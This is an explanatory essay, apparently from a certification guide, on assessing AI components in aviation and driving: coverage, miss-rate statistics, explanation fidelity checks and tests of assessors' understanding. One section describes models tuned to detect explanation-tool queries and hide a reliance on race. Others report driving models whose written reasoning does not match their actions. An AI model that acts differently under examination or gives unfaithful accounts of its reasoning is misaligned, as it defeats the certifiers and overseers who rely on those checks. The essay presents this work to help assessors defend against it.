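In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose removing irrelevant cells before measuring coverage. Developers first merge conditions that describe nearly the same thing, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then work out how the remaining conditions depend on each other, exclude combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide the rest into bands. Each untested cell becomes the description of a new test.

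The researchers tried this on VerticalCAS, which recommends climbs and descents to avoid another aircraft. Its five inputs are the height difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice.

| Step | Cells left |
|---|---|
| Combine all bands: 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 | 55,296,000 |
| Use a single band for the other aircraft's vertical speed and for the previous advice | 192,000 |
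| Exclude encounters that cannot become a near miss in time, or in which the aircraft are moving apart | 76,416 |

The time restriction follows from how fast the aircraft can climb or descend, which is at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53.3 feet per second. The study counts a vertical distance of 100 feet as a near miss. With 10 seconds left, a near miss is possible only if the height difference is now at most

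100 + 53.3 × 10 = 633 feet.

The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but these filled only 2,001 of the 76,416 cells, or 2.62 per cent. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, so the low figure does not count against VerticalCAS. But assessors should not take the size of a test log as evidence of its breadth.

Assessors should also examine how an applicant shrinks the domain. In this study, most of the reduction came from fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed, which is justified only if that aircraft flies level. Stefani and colleagues say the later exclusions preserve all safety-relevant combinations. But those exclusions remove cells in which the two aircraft are moving apart, and a certifier might want to keep them because bad advice could turn the aircraft back towards each other.

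The method suits conditions that can be ordered, such as the height of the sun. Types of ground have no natural order and would need separate treatment. A cell also counts as covered after one test, even if the system fails that test. Stefani and colleagues therefore consider coverage necessary for safety but not sufficient.

### Deriving the required miss rate

The safety assessment should determine how many misses are acceptable. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive such a limit for an emergency braking system that warns pilots about no-entry signs during taxiing.

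The safety assessment allows the learned component to fail on 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 because an average flight passes two signs. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If every image had the same independent chance p of a miss, the probability of failure would be

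P = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. P reaches the limit of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a P of about 0.00005. The network may thus miss the sign in one image out of ten.

However, successive images of the same sign, like the photographs of the sunbather, are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. In the worst case, a network that misses 10 per cent of images would miss every image of one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit of 2 in 10,000. Pai defends assuming independence when setting the requirement, but not when checking whether the system meets it. Assessors should therefore test the whole system against the limit, using realistic sequences of images.

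For the example drone, suppose the certifier tolerates one landing on a person in 10 million deliveries, and that somebody is on the landing site in one delivery out of 10,000 (both invented). Without other protection, the share of occupied sites on which the drone may start to land is

(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000) = 1 ÷ 1,000.

The company claimed a rate below 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times stricter than the safety target requires. But if gardens are occupied in 1 in 1,000 deliveries, the limit falls to 1 in 10,000. The assessors therefore need evidence about both the network and how often people are in the gardens.

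A runtime monitor can relax the requirement for the network. If an infrared camera stopped nine out of ten landings on people the network had missed, the network could miss ten times as many people as it could without the camera. The company would have to measure the camera's success rate on people the network misses, because the camera and the network may fail together on hot days.

### How many tests without a miss are enough

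Suppose that a system misses a fraction p of people and that the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no misses in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the assessors choose n so that this chance is only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. An applicant needs about 3,000 tests without a miss to support a miss rate below 0.1 per cent, and about 300,000 to support one below 0.001 per cent.

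The confidence level describes the reliability of the test procedure. If the true miss rate were 0.1 per cent or more, at most one in 20 such series would contain no misses. If the plan allows for one miss, the series needs about 4,740 tests to support the same limit. An applicant that finds a miss, retrains the network and passes the same tests has not met the condition, because retraining may have fitted the network to those tests.

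For the drone, a test is an attempt to land on an occupied site. At 100 attempts a day, 3,000 would take a month, but 300,000 would take more than eight years. The assessors suggest that the company reduce its claim to the 1 in 1,000 that the safety target requires.

The company retrains the network with more images of people lying down and makes 3,000 attempts without a miss. It used 300 people (with dummies for the dangerous poses), tested each ten times, and did all the tests in 20 gardens. How much this supports depends on what causes misses:

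| If misses depend on | Independent tests | Miss rate supported |
|---|---|---|
| Details that change with every attempt, such as the camera's exact position | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| The person | 300 | 1% |
| The garden | 20 | 14% |

As in the company's first test, repetitions with the same person may add little. The true position may lie between these rows. Although there were no misses, the assessors can check the log for scores just below 0.95. If those scores come mostly from a few people or gardens, the assessors should not count the attempts as independent.

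A good overall result can also hide poor performance on a rare group. Even if the company had tested 3,000 different people in 3,000 gardens, perhaps only 60 would have been lying down. Sixty tests without a miss support only the claim that the system misses fewer than about 5 per cent of people in that position.

When a requirement allows frequent misses, as with Pai's sign detector, the applicant can estimate the miss rate instead of looking for a series of images with no misses. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images give at least a 99.9 per cent chance that the estimate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true rate. The formula behind this calculation works for any distribution of images but is conservative, so other methods may need fewer images.

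### Whether testing can replace understanding

Assessors could see the network pass thousands of tests and still not know how it recognises a person. According to Halldale, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if nobody can understand or track their processing. The association also wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers, so it has a stake in the outcome, but many researchers without that interest share its concern about opacity.

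The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. People can follow the actual calculation in such a model, for example a short list of rules, so they do not need a separate explanation that might be wrong. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or speed.

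A medical case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 supports this view. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was among the most accurate. A more readable model contained a rule that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had died less often in the data because hospitals had given them intensive care, so using the rule to send them home would have been dangerous. Ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to see it.

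This argument is harder to apply to the drone because nobody can write a short list of rules for telling a sunbather from a towel in raw pixels. Rudin and others have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but assessors would still have to trust a learned measure of similarity.

The philosopher Alex John London argued the opposite, also in 2019. Doctors use some treatments without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. On this view, a certifier should mainly check whether a system performs reliably in its intended conditions. Testing measures this directly and works for any kind of model. A persuasive explanation, however, may distract from poor performance.

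*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas for systems at assurance level D. It proposes minimal validation for simple, readable models and extensive validation for neural networks, partly because networks are hard to interpret. But a readable model is safer only if someone reads it critically. The asthma rule could have gone into use if validation had been minimal and the reader had been inattentive.

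How far testing can replace understanding depends largely on how rare failures must be. Testing for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is practical, but a limit of one in a billion would need about three billion independent tests. Christensen and colleagues say that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, because it only samples the possible inputs. For the most serious failures, applicants therefore need something besides tests, such as a formal proof, an independent safeguard or a model simple enough to check.

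A more modest case for explanations is that they help assessors find failures nobody has tested for. Suppose a saliency map of a garden with a person in it highlights the edge of the lawn instead of the person. The assessors suspect that the network relies on short grass, and ask the company to fly the drone over dummies lying in long grass. If the map was misleading, the company has wasted a few flights, but nobody has approved the drone because of the map. A misleading map could still draw attention away from the real weakness, so the assessors should keep some tests that do not depend on it.

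This is the most convincing use for explanations of the drone's network, because the safety claim then rests on tests rather than a picture. If a readable model performs about as well, the certifier should prefer it, because assessors can look for bad rules directly. Assessors should keep the flights over long grass separate from the 3,000 attempts, since deliberately difficult cases do not measure the miss rate in ordinary gardens. If the network misses the dummies and the company retrains it, the 3,000 attempts have to start again.

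## Checking that explanations are true of the system

Some applicants will use explanations not only to suggest tests but also as evidence that a learned component works for the right reasons. Assessors then need to check each explanation's fidelity, which is how closely it matches what causes the system's behaviour. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) warn in *Explainable AI* that explanations added after the fact can create "a false sense of understanding" and therefore need rigorous validation.

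### What each kind of explanation can answer

Applicants may offer five main kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Output | Question it can answer, if it is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map, such as a saliency map | An importance score for each part of an image | Which parts of this image most affected the result? |
| Feature ranking, such as SHAP | A number for each input | How much did each input contribute to this result? |
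| Counterfactual | An altered input that gives a different result | What change would have led to another decision? |
| Causal graph | Conditions and events joined by arrows | What would happen if someone changed this condition? |
| Written reasoning | Sentences that a model produces along with its action | What reason did the model state? |

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) notes that heat maps show where the important part of an image is but not what the model detects there. If a map from the example drone highlights a sunbather, the network may be responding to her shape, her towel or her shadow.

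SHAP relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the drone's network scores a garden 0.98 when both a person and her shadow are hidden, 0.96 when only the person is visible, 0.30 when only the shadow is visible, and 0.10 when both are (all invented). The person's contribution is the average drop in the score when she is revealed before the shadow and after it:

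[(0.98 − 0.96) + (0.30 − 0.10)] ÷ 2 = 0.11.

The same calculation gives 0.77 for the shadow, so SHAP ranks the shadow first. This is a useful warning, but assessors also need the score of 0.96 without the shadow to see that the drone might land on her under an overcast sky. The calculation also grows quickly, since 20 parts of an image have more than a million combinations, so SHAP tools usually estimate the contributions from a sample.

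Counterfactuals can expose a shortcut, a feature that a model uses only because it happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that detects whether a face is smiling. A counterfactual that changes the mouth suggests that the classifier works properly, while one that leaves the mouth unchanged and makes a watermark more visible suggests that it relies on the watermark.

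### Matching the explanation to the safety standard

A safety standard may require information that the applicant's type of explanation cannot provide. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization, describes a causal chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness in an AI component, producing an error that can spread through the system. The safety analysis must identify the faults, weaknesses and errors in this chain. A SHAP ranking does not show how one event leads to the next, so it cannot supply the chain even if every number in it is correct.

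*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines which explanations could meet such demands. It derives 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 (malfunctions in vehicles), ISO 21448 (hazards that arise without a malfunction) and AMLAS. The criteria cover seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents.

The researchers scored six methods against each criterion: SHAP, GradCAM (a heat-map method), counterfactuals, written reasoning, and two causal methods, structural causal models and causal tracing. A structural causal model is a causal graph with a formula for each effect. A method earned 2 points if its type of output contains what the criterion requires, 1 if it contains only part of it, and 0 if it cannot contain it.

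Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8 points. The explanation should contain a directed chain from a condition to the hazard, state the size of the effects, rule out other factors that could produce the same pattern, and list the triggering conditions. Structural causal models scored 8. The best non-causal method, counterfactuals, scored 3. The gap is

(8 − 3) ÷ 8 = 62.5%.

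Priyadershi and colleagues consider a causal method necessary at a stage if the gap between causal and non-causal scores is at least 30 per cent. The gap was 50 per cent for both data management and incident investigation. At the other four stages, including verification and runtime monitoring, non-causal methods scored at least as well. Lowering any single score by one step would not change the three findings that favour causal methods.

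These verdicts depend heavily on how the researchers read the standards, and the researchers also did the scoring themselves. They took "causal" evidence to mean evidence of what would happen if someone intervened, and acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. A causal graph has arrows by definition, so it passes the first criterion even if every arrow is wrong.

Their own test shows how much this last point matters. They tested a structural causal model, SHAP and written reasoning on one driving model, using 1,996 real driving clips and seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog and darkness. In a "silent failure", the disturbance moved the end of the planned path by more than a metre but did not change the model's written reasoning. SHAP put the true disturbance among its top five features in 52.9 per cent of the silent failures they matched. In one where it did not,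 brighter images disrupted the car's approach to a stop signal, and SHAP ranked brightness eighth.

The causal graph linked only three of the seven disturbances (brightness, darkness and image noise) to changes in the path. A simple comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips found that all seven changed it. With a less strict statistical threshold, the graph also included fog, but it never included rain, motion blur or a blocked sensor. An assessor who assumed the graph was complete would have concluded that rain did not affect the path.

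All the researchers work for NVIDIA, the chip maker that also supplied the driving model and the clips, and they tested only this one system. Assessors can use the criteria to reject an explanation of the wrong type early, but they still have to check whether one of the right type is true. They should also keep the simpler methods because, as Priyadershi and colleagues point out, a ranking or a before-and-after comparison can help identify possible causes when the causal graph is weak.

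### Four checks of fidelity

Assessors can check an explanation by intervening and comparing what happens with what the explanation implies:

1. **Plant a known cause.** Train a copy of the model that has to rely on a chosen feature, and see whether the explanation identifies it.
2. **Randomise the model.** Replace the learned weights with random numbers, and see whether the explanation changes.
3. **Remove the cited feature.** See whether the system's behaviour changes.
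4. **Make small changes to the input.** See whether the explanation and the behaviour change together.

Planting and randomising test the tool that produces the explanations. Removal and small changes test particular explanations of the system awaiting approval.

### Planting a known cause

Adding a watermark to some training images does not guarantee that a model will use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this problem with photographs of similar bird species. They replaced the species labels with two labels assigned at random, then altered every image with one of those labels, for example by blurring it or adding a watermark. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a model that ignored the alteration could get only about half the answers right.

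Of 100 models trained this way, 70 got more than 95 per cent right, so they must have been using the alteration. A faithful heat map for these models should put almost all its weight on the altered region. None of the five methods tested did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 per cent of its weight on altered regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have put 40 per cent there. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a model can use either to choose a label.

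In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays and dog photographs. Heat maps could reveal a model's reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and chose images that contained it, but they were much less reliable for the blur. Maps of images without the tag gave little sign of a problem with the model, and maps of models that ignored the tag often highlighted it.

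Heat maps are therefore better at confirming a suspected shortcut than at finding an unknown one. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction back to regions of particular training images and report that this reveals shortcuts that conventional methods miss. Assessors who have the drone's training images could try this.

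No explanation method works best everywhere. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested nine methods on artificial data, which let them remove each part of an input cleanly and measure its true effect on the model. On a scale where 1 means an explanation matches those effects perfectly, simple gradient maps scored 0.98 for tables of numbers, but no method scored above 0.38 for black-and-white images. One version of SHAP scored 0.60 for tables and 0.007 for time series, perhaps partly because they had simplified the calculation.

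An applicant cannot show that an explanation tool works on garden photographs by citing its success on tabular data. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" of the tool on models that are certain to rely on known features before using it on the real model.

### A planted cause for the example drone

The drone's maker presents heat maps as evidence that its network responds to people and ignores the lawn. The assessors ask for a dry run of the mapping tool, with these steps (all numbers invented):

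1. The maker takes 5,000 garden photographs and labels each one "clear" or "occupied" by tossing a coin. It adds an orange disc to the bottom left corner of every image labelled "clear". The disc covers 2 per cent of the image.
2. It trains a copy of the network on 4,000 of these images and tests it on the other 1,000. The copy gets 980 right. Without the disc it could expect to get about 500 right, so it must be using the disc.
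3. It trains a second copy on the true labels, with discs added to half the images at random. The assessors confirm that adding a disc hardly changes this copy's scores.
4. The assessors run the mapping tool on both copies and measure how much of each map's weight falls on the corner.

| Model and images | Average weight on the corner | What a faithful map would show |
|---|---|---|
| First copy, disc present | 84% | Nearly 100% |
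| First copy, disc absent | 6% | Nearly 100% |
| Second copy, disc present | 21% | Close to 0% |

The tool finds the disc when it is present. When the disc is absent, the first copy labels the image "occupied" because the corner is empty, and the tool misses this almost entirely. The real network may label a garden "clear" because it detects nothing that resembles a person. To explain that label, a map would have to show the effect of an absence, which is what the tool does worst. A wrong "clear" is also the error that could injure someone.

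The result for the second copy is a false alarm, because the maps put ten times as much weight on the disc as its size would suggest, although this copy ignores it. A map that highlights a sunbather therefore does not prove that the network is responding to her.

A bright disc is also much easier to find than the length of the grass. The assessors repeat the test with a slight blur over the lawn. The maps put 62 per cent of their weight on the lawn, but it covers 60 per cent of the average image, so a random map would do almost as well. The assessors decide that they can use the maps to suggest further tests, but not to support the claim that the network ignores the lawn.

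Even a perfect result would not have proved that claim, because the test uses copies rather than the network awaiting approval. It would have shown only that the tool can find this kind of cause in a network of this design.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone erases the learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which left no real relationship between images and labels to learn.

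Plain gradient maps and GradCAM changed in both tests. The crisply outlined maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network. With another method, Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised much of the network, although the map's values had changed considerably. Assessors should therefore compare maps numerically as well as by eye.

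Later work found limits to what this test can prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of random noise score very well because two noise maps have nothing in common. They also explain that a faithful map may stay partly the same after the upper layers are randomised, because if the lower layers do not respond to a plain stretch of water, the layers above them will not either. In their removal tests, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradient maps.

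Assessors should therefore not use this test to rank tools. If a tool's maps barely change when all the weights are randomized, the applicant should have to explain why before relying on the maps. A tool that passes still needs the planted-cause test, which a tool that produces random noise would fail.

### Removing what the explanation cites

If a heat map shows that the drone's network relies on a person's legs, covering the legs should change the score more than covering an equal area of lawn. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes the common version of this test, in which researchers remove pixels in order of their supposed importance and measure how quickly the model's accuracy falls.

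*F-Fidelity* (2024) points out that removing pixels creates images unlike anything the model saw in training, such as photographs with black patches, so the model's output may change for that reason alone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues address this by removing the pixels from the training images as well, retraining the model and then measuring its accuracy.

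Retraining has its own drawbacks. The new model may reach the same accuracy by using a different feature, and the test would then wrongly reject a correct explanation of the old one. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) also discusses how the removed area can give away the answer. For example, a person-shaped hole still reveals that someone was there. A more basic objection for a certifier is that the retrained model is not the one awaiting approval.

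Covering one feature of an image at a time can also miss features that the network uses. If the network can recognise a sunbather from either her shape or her shadow, covering only one won't change its answer, and assessors may wrongly conclude that neither matters. They should cover the two features separately and together.

Certifiers should test adding a feature as well as removing one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) edited single emotional words in texts. The explanation methods identified the effects of inserted words better than chance, but not those of removed words.

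The drone's assessors can avoid strange images by changing the garden itself. They photograph a dummy on a lawn from 20 metres, then remove the dummy and photograph the lawn again a minute later. If the map highlighted the dummy but the score stays the same, the map was probably wrong about this image. They can test the suspected reliance on short grass by photographing the dummy before and after someone mows the lawn.

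### Repeating the explanation with small changes

An explanation should stay much the same when a small change to the input doesn't affect the system's behaviour, and it should change when the cause of the behaviour changes. Assessors need to test both, because a tool that gave the same explanation for every input would pass the first test without showing what caused the behaviour.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether the written explanations of an NVIDIA driving model changed along with its planned path. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare to images from 1,996 driving scenes. When the text changed, the path moved about five times as far on average as when the text stayed the same. But the two did not always change together. Darkening the images changed 39 per cent of the explanations, while the average error of the path rose by only 5 centimetres. The researchers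 counted even a single different word as a change, so some of the changed explanations may have kept their meaning.

For the drone, the assessors could shift a photograph by a few pixels or brighten it slightly. If the score stays at 0.97 but the highlighted area jumps from the patio to a hedge, they should not draw conclusions from either map.

### When the applicant chooses the explanation

Applicants want approval, and they usually know which explanations look reassuring. Even an honest applicant can select misleading ones, because different tools often disagree about the same result. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) notes that tools can disagree even when each is faithful, since they calculate importance differently.

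Suppose the drone's maker tries five tools on an image, and each has a 30 per cent chance of highlighting the person even though the network is responding to something else (invented numbers). If the tools err independently, the chance that at least one map looks right is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

The maker can put that map in its report without falsifying anything. It can make a similar choice among settings and among photographs.

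An applicant can also tune the model or the explanation to mislead a certifier. In 2019, Juyeon Heo and colleagues adjusted the weights of image classifiers so that their heat maps changed drastically while their accuracy hardly fell. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to produce misleading explanations from SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, which both query a model with artificial inputs. They built a program that detected these inputs and used a harmless feature to classify them, while classifying real people by race. The explanations could therefore hide the program's reliance on race.

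Requiring a high score for explanation quality does not solve this, because an applicant can tune for the score too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) makes this argument about common measures for language models. There are also many measures to choose from. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400.

The best protection is for the assessors to control the test. They should choose the tool and its settings, and set the pass marks, before anyone sees the results. They should choose the images themselves and include cases where the network failed, such as the images of people lying down that the drone's network missed in its first test. They should then run the tool on a network with the same digital fingerprint as the one awaiting approval. Assessors can run SHAP if they can query the network, but for gradient maps they also need its weights.

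The assessors should also ask for every explanation the applicant produced, just as they ask for the results of failed flight tests. Comparing the network's scores on real photographs with its scores on the tool's artificial images may show whether it behaves differently when it is being examined. If two tools that passed the dry run still disagree, the assessors should leave the question open until they can settle it with an intervention, such as removing the dummy.

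### Written reasoning from driving models

Some driving models produce a sentence such as "slow down because the lead vehicle is braking" along with a planned path. The sentence is attractive as evidence because an assessor can read it without training in machine learning. But *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a model's driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. A model can have the first without the second. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains one way this happens: some models derive both the text and the path from the same visual information, so the path does not depend on the text.

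Researchers can test whether the path depends on the text by editing the text and checking whether the path changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models this way. Changing the meaning of the text usually moved the path far less than blanking the camera images did. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted instructions to brake, turn or accelerate into the same scene and got nearly identical paths, as long as the model had images or a record of the car's recent motion.

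The two studies differ on one model, Alpamayo-1.5. *CausalDriveBench* found that the text had no measurable influence, whereas Manalu and colleagues found that its effect was up to 19 per cent as large as that of blanking the cameras. Both found that the text mattered much less than the images.

Text that agrees with the action is not enough either, because it may have little influence on that action. In AutoVLA, one of the models Manalu and colleagues tested, the path went to the side stated in the text in 187 of 202 cases on one set of scenes, yet changing the meaning of the text had little effect on the path. For Alpamayo-1.5, the path went to the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. This figure may understate the agreement, because the researchers looked only at where the path ended, so a small move to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction.

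Assessors should record and test the system's written reasoning like any other output. They can edit the text, remove an object it mentions from the scene, and compare the stated action with what the car does. If the text stays the same under every scene change that alters the car's path, it cannot explain why the car acted as it did.

Such text may still be useful as a warning signal, since a sudden change in it often accompanies a change in the path. A lack of change in the text is much less informative. In the quarter of disturbed cases where the path moved most, Priyadershi and colleagues found that the written reasoning changed only 48.4 per cent of the time, so a monitor that relied on the text alone would have missed more than half of these cases.

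## Testing whether assessors understand the system

Assessors can have a complete and accurate account of a system and still be wrong about what it will do. Under the example drone's repaired landing rules, the 30-second clock keeps running while the drone descends. Suppose the drone holds for 20 seconds, starts to descend, and at 35 seconds photographs a woman who has just walked underneath. An assessor who has read every rule may expect it to climb back and wait for her to leave. The drone does return to Holding, but the 30 seconds are over, so it diverts after the next image. The maker disclosed the rules accurately, but the assessor combined them incorrectly, and only a test of the assessor would reveal that mistake.

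### How people misread exact rules

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can judge a robot's behaviour from rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation that states what must hold during given periods of time. The 62 adult participants saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, along with rules that limited the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether the rules were valid, meaning that blue would win whatever permitted moves it made, whether they allowed a plan that loses, or whether no plan could satisfy them.

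Each participant received instructions and practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases drawn from a set of 60. The rules appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

On average, participants judged 45 per cent of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to prefer the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

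Participants mostly erred by judging flawed rules to be valid, which should worry a certifier. Most of their answers were right when the rules were valid, but most were wrong when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the rules allowed.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The 13 who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Familiarity with these methods was only weakly correlated with higher scores. Siu told MIT News that researchers mistake the precision of formal specifications for interpretability to humans. The study also reviewed 25 papers that claimed such interpretability, none of which had tested the claim on people.

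Most participants came from the general public and were new to the task, so 45 per cent is not an estimate of how well certification engineers would do. A model checker could also have answered these questions by searching every plan, but someone has to decide which property it should check and foresee what that property permits.

### Attempts to improve understanding

Siu and four other researchers ran a follow-up that tried a method from education, in which learners work through examples. The follow-up, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), gave each of 55 participants ten cases. One group had to produce sample plays before answering, a second group did the same while software checked that the plays obeyed the rules, and a control group only answered.

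| Group | Average correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Sample plays, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Sample plays with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and no group was significantly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. These scores exclude eight participants who gave up. They also do not show an improvement on the earlier 45 per cent, because this time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

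Participants had to produce three winning plays to answer "valid" and one losing play to answer "invalid". When the rules were invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with plays that obeyed the rules. Finding three legal wins may have convinced people that the robot couldn't lose without breaking the rules. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Assessors can likewise ask how the drone could land on someone without breaking any of its rules.

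More expertise in logic may not be enough. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and colleagues found that researchers in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to those of learners. People do better when the task is narrower. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic could match formal queries about a simulated car with descriptions in words, though some confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored part of a query. In *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) had students interpret formulas with and without descriptions written by a language model. Such descriptions may make the notation easier to read, but notation was probably not the main difficulty for Siu's participants, who did no better with English text.

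### Explanations that reassure and explanations that help

People can also become more confident without understanding more. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, especially when the explanations were longer, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues gave 162 participants an unreliable system for a task in which errors are hard to spot. Participants who saw its potentially misleading explanations as well as its predictions trusted it more, and changed their answers to match it more often, than those who saw only its predictions.

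Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five explanation methods in 2020 by asking people to predict a model's outputs. The explanations clearly helped in very few cases. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones helped, so asking assessors whether an applicant's explanations are clear cannot replace testing them.

Some explanations do help people predict an agent's behaviour. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, simulated a search-and-rescue team and asked 29 participants to predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. For the best automatic method, they trained a decision tree to imitate the agent, extracted the rules behind each move and had a language model put them into words. These explanations roughly quadrupled the odds of a correct prediction, so someone who would otherwise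 be right half the time would be right about 80 per cent of the time. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between these explanations and ones written by a human expert.

Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations that a language model wrote from examples of the agent's moves. The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times higher with the decision-tree explanations, yet participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds. In interviews, some said they knew an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have fitted another agent. Participants also could not reliably detect false statements. The participants were university students and the agents' strategies were fairly simple, but the study shows that explanations can be useful and that readers may not notice when an explanation is not useful.

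Assessors may understand a system better through practice than through explanations. In *Let people fail!* (2024), people who taught themselves a task by trial and error did better in a later test than most groups helped by a robot or computer that gave explanations, particularly on questions about new scenarios. The self-taught people also took more actions during training, so their advantage may have come from the extra practice. Assessors should therefore use the applicant's simulator as well as read the applicant's documents.

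An applicant may offer results from tests that use a language model in place of human assessors, which cost less to run. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had one language model predict how another would answer related questions, and found that the predictions improved when the predictor was given the other model's explanations. This shows that the explanations contain useful information, but not that human assessors can extract it.

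### A prediction test for assessors

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, because ratings of their own understanding record only opinions. They list several measures, including predicting a system's next action. A certifier could adapt this into the following test:

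1. Someone who is neither an assessor nor employed by the applicant prepares the scenarios. The certifier sets the pass marks before anyone sees a result.
2. The assessors study the applicant's file and practise with the simulator.
3. Each assessor works alone. For each scenario, the assessor sees the situation up to the moment of decision and writes down what the system will do next, why, and how confident they are, as a percentage.
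4. The certifier runs the system awaiting approval in the same scenarios and scores the predictions.
5. The assessors go through their errors with the logs and decide what they still need to learn or request.

Researchers have already tested people's understanding of robots by asking them to predict what a robot will do. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) paused videos of a robot talking with two people just before it intervened, and asked viewers to predict its decision without an explanation. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) asked people to predict a robot's action in five random states and rate their certainty from 1 to 7. Certainty ratings given as percentages are more useful to a certifier, who can compare them with the share of correct answers.

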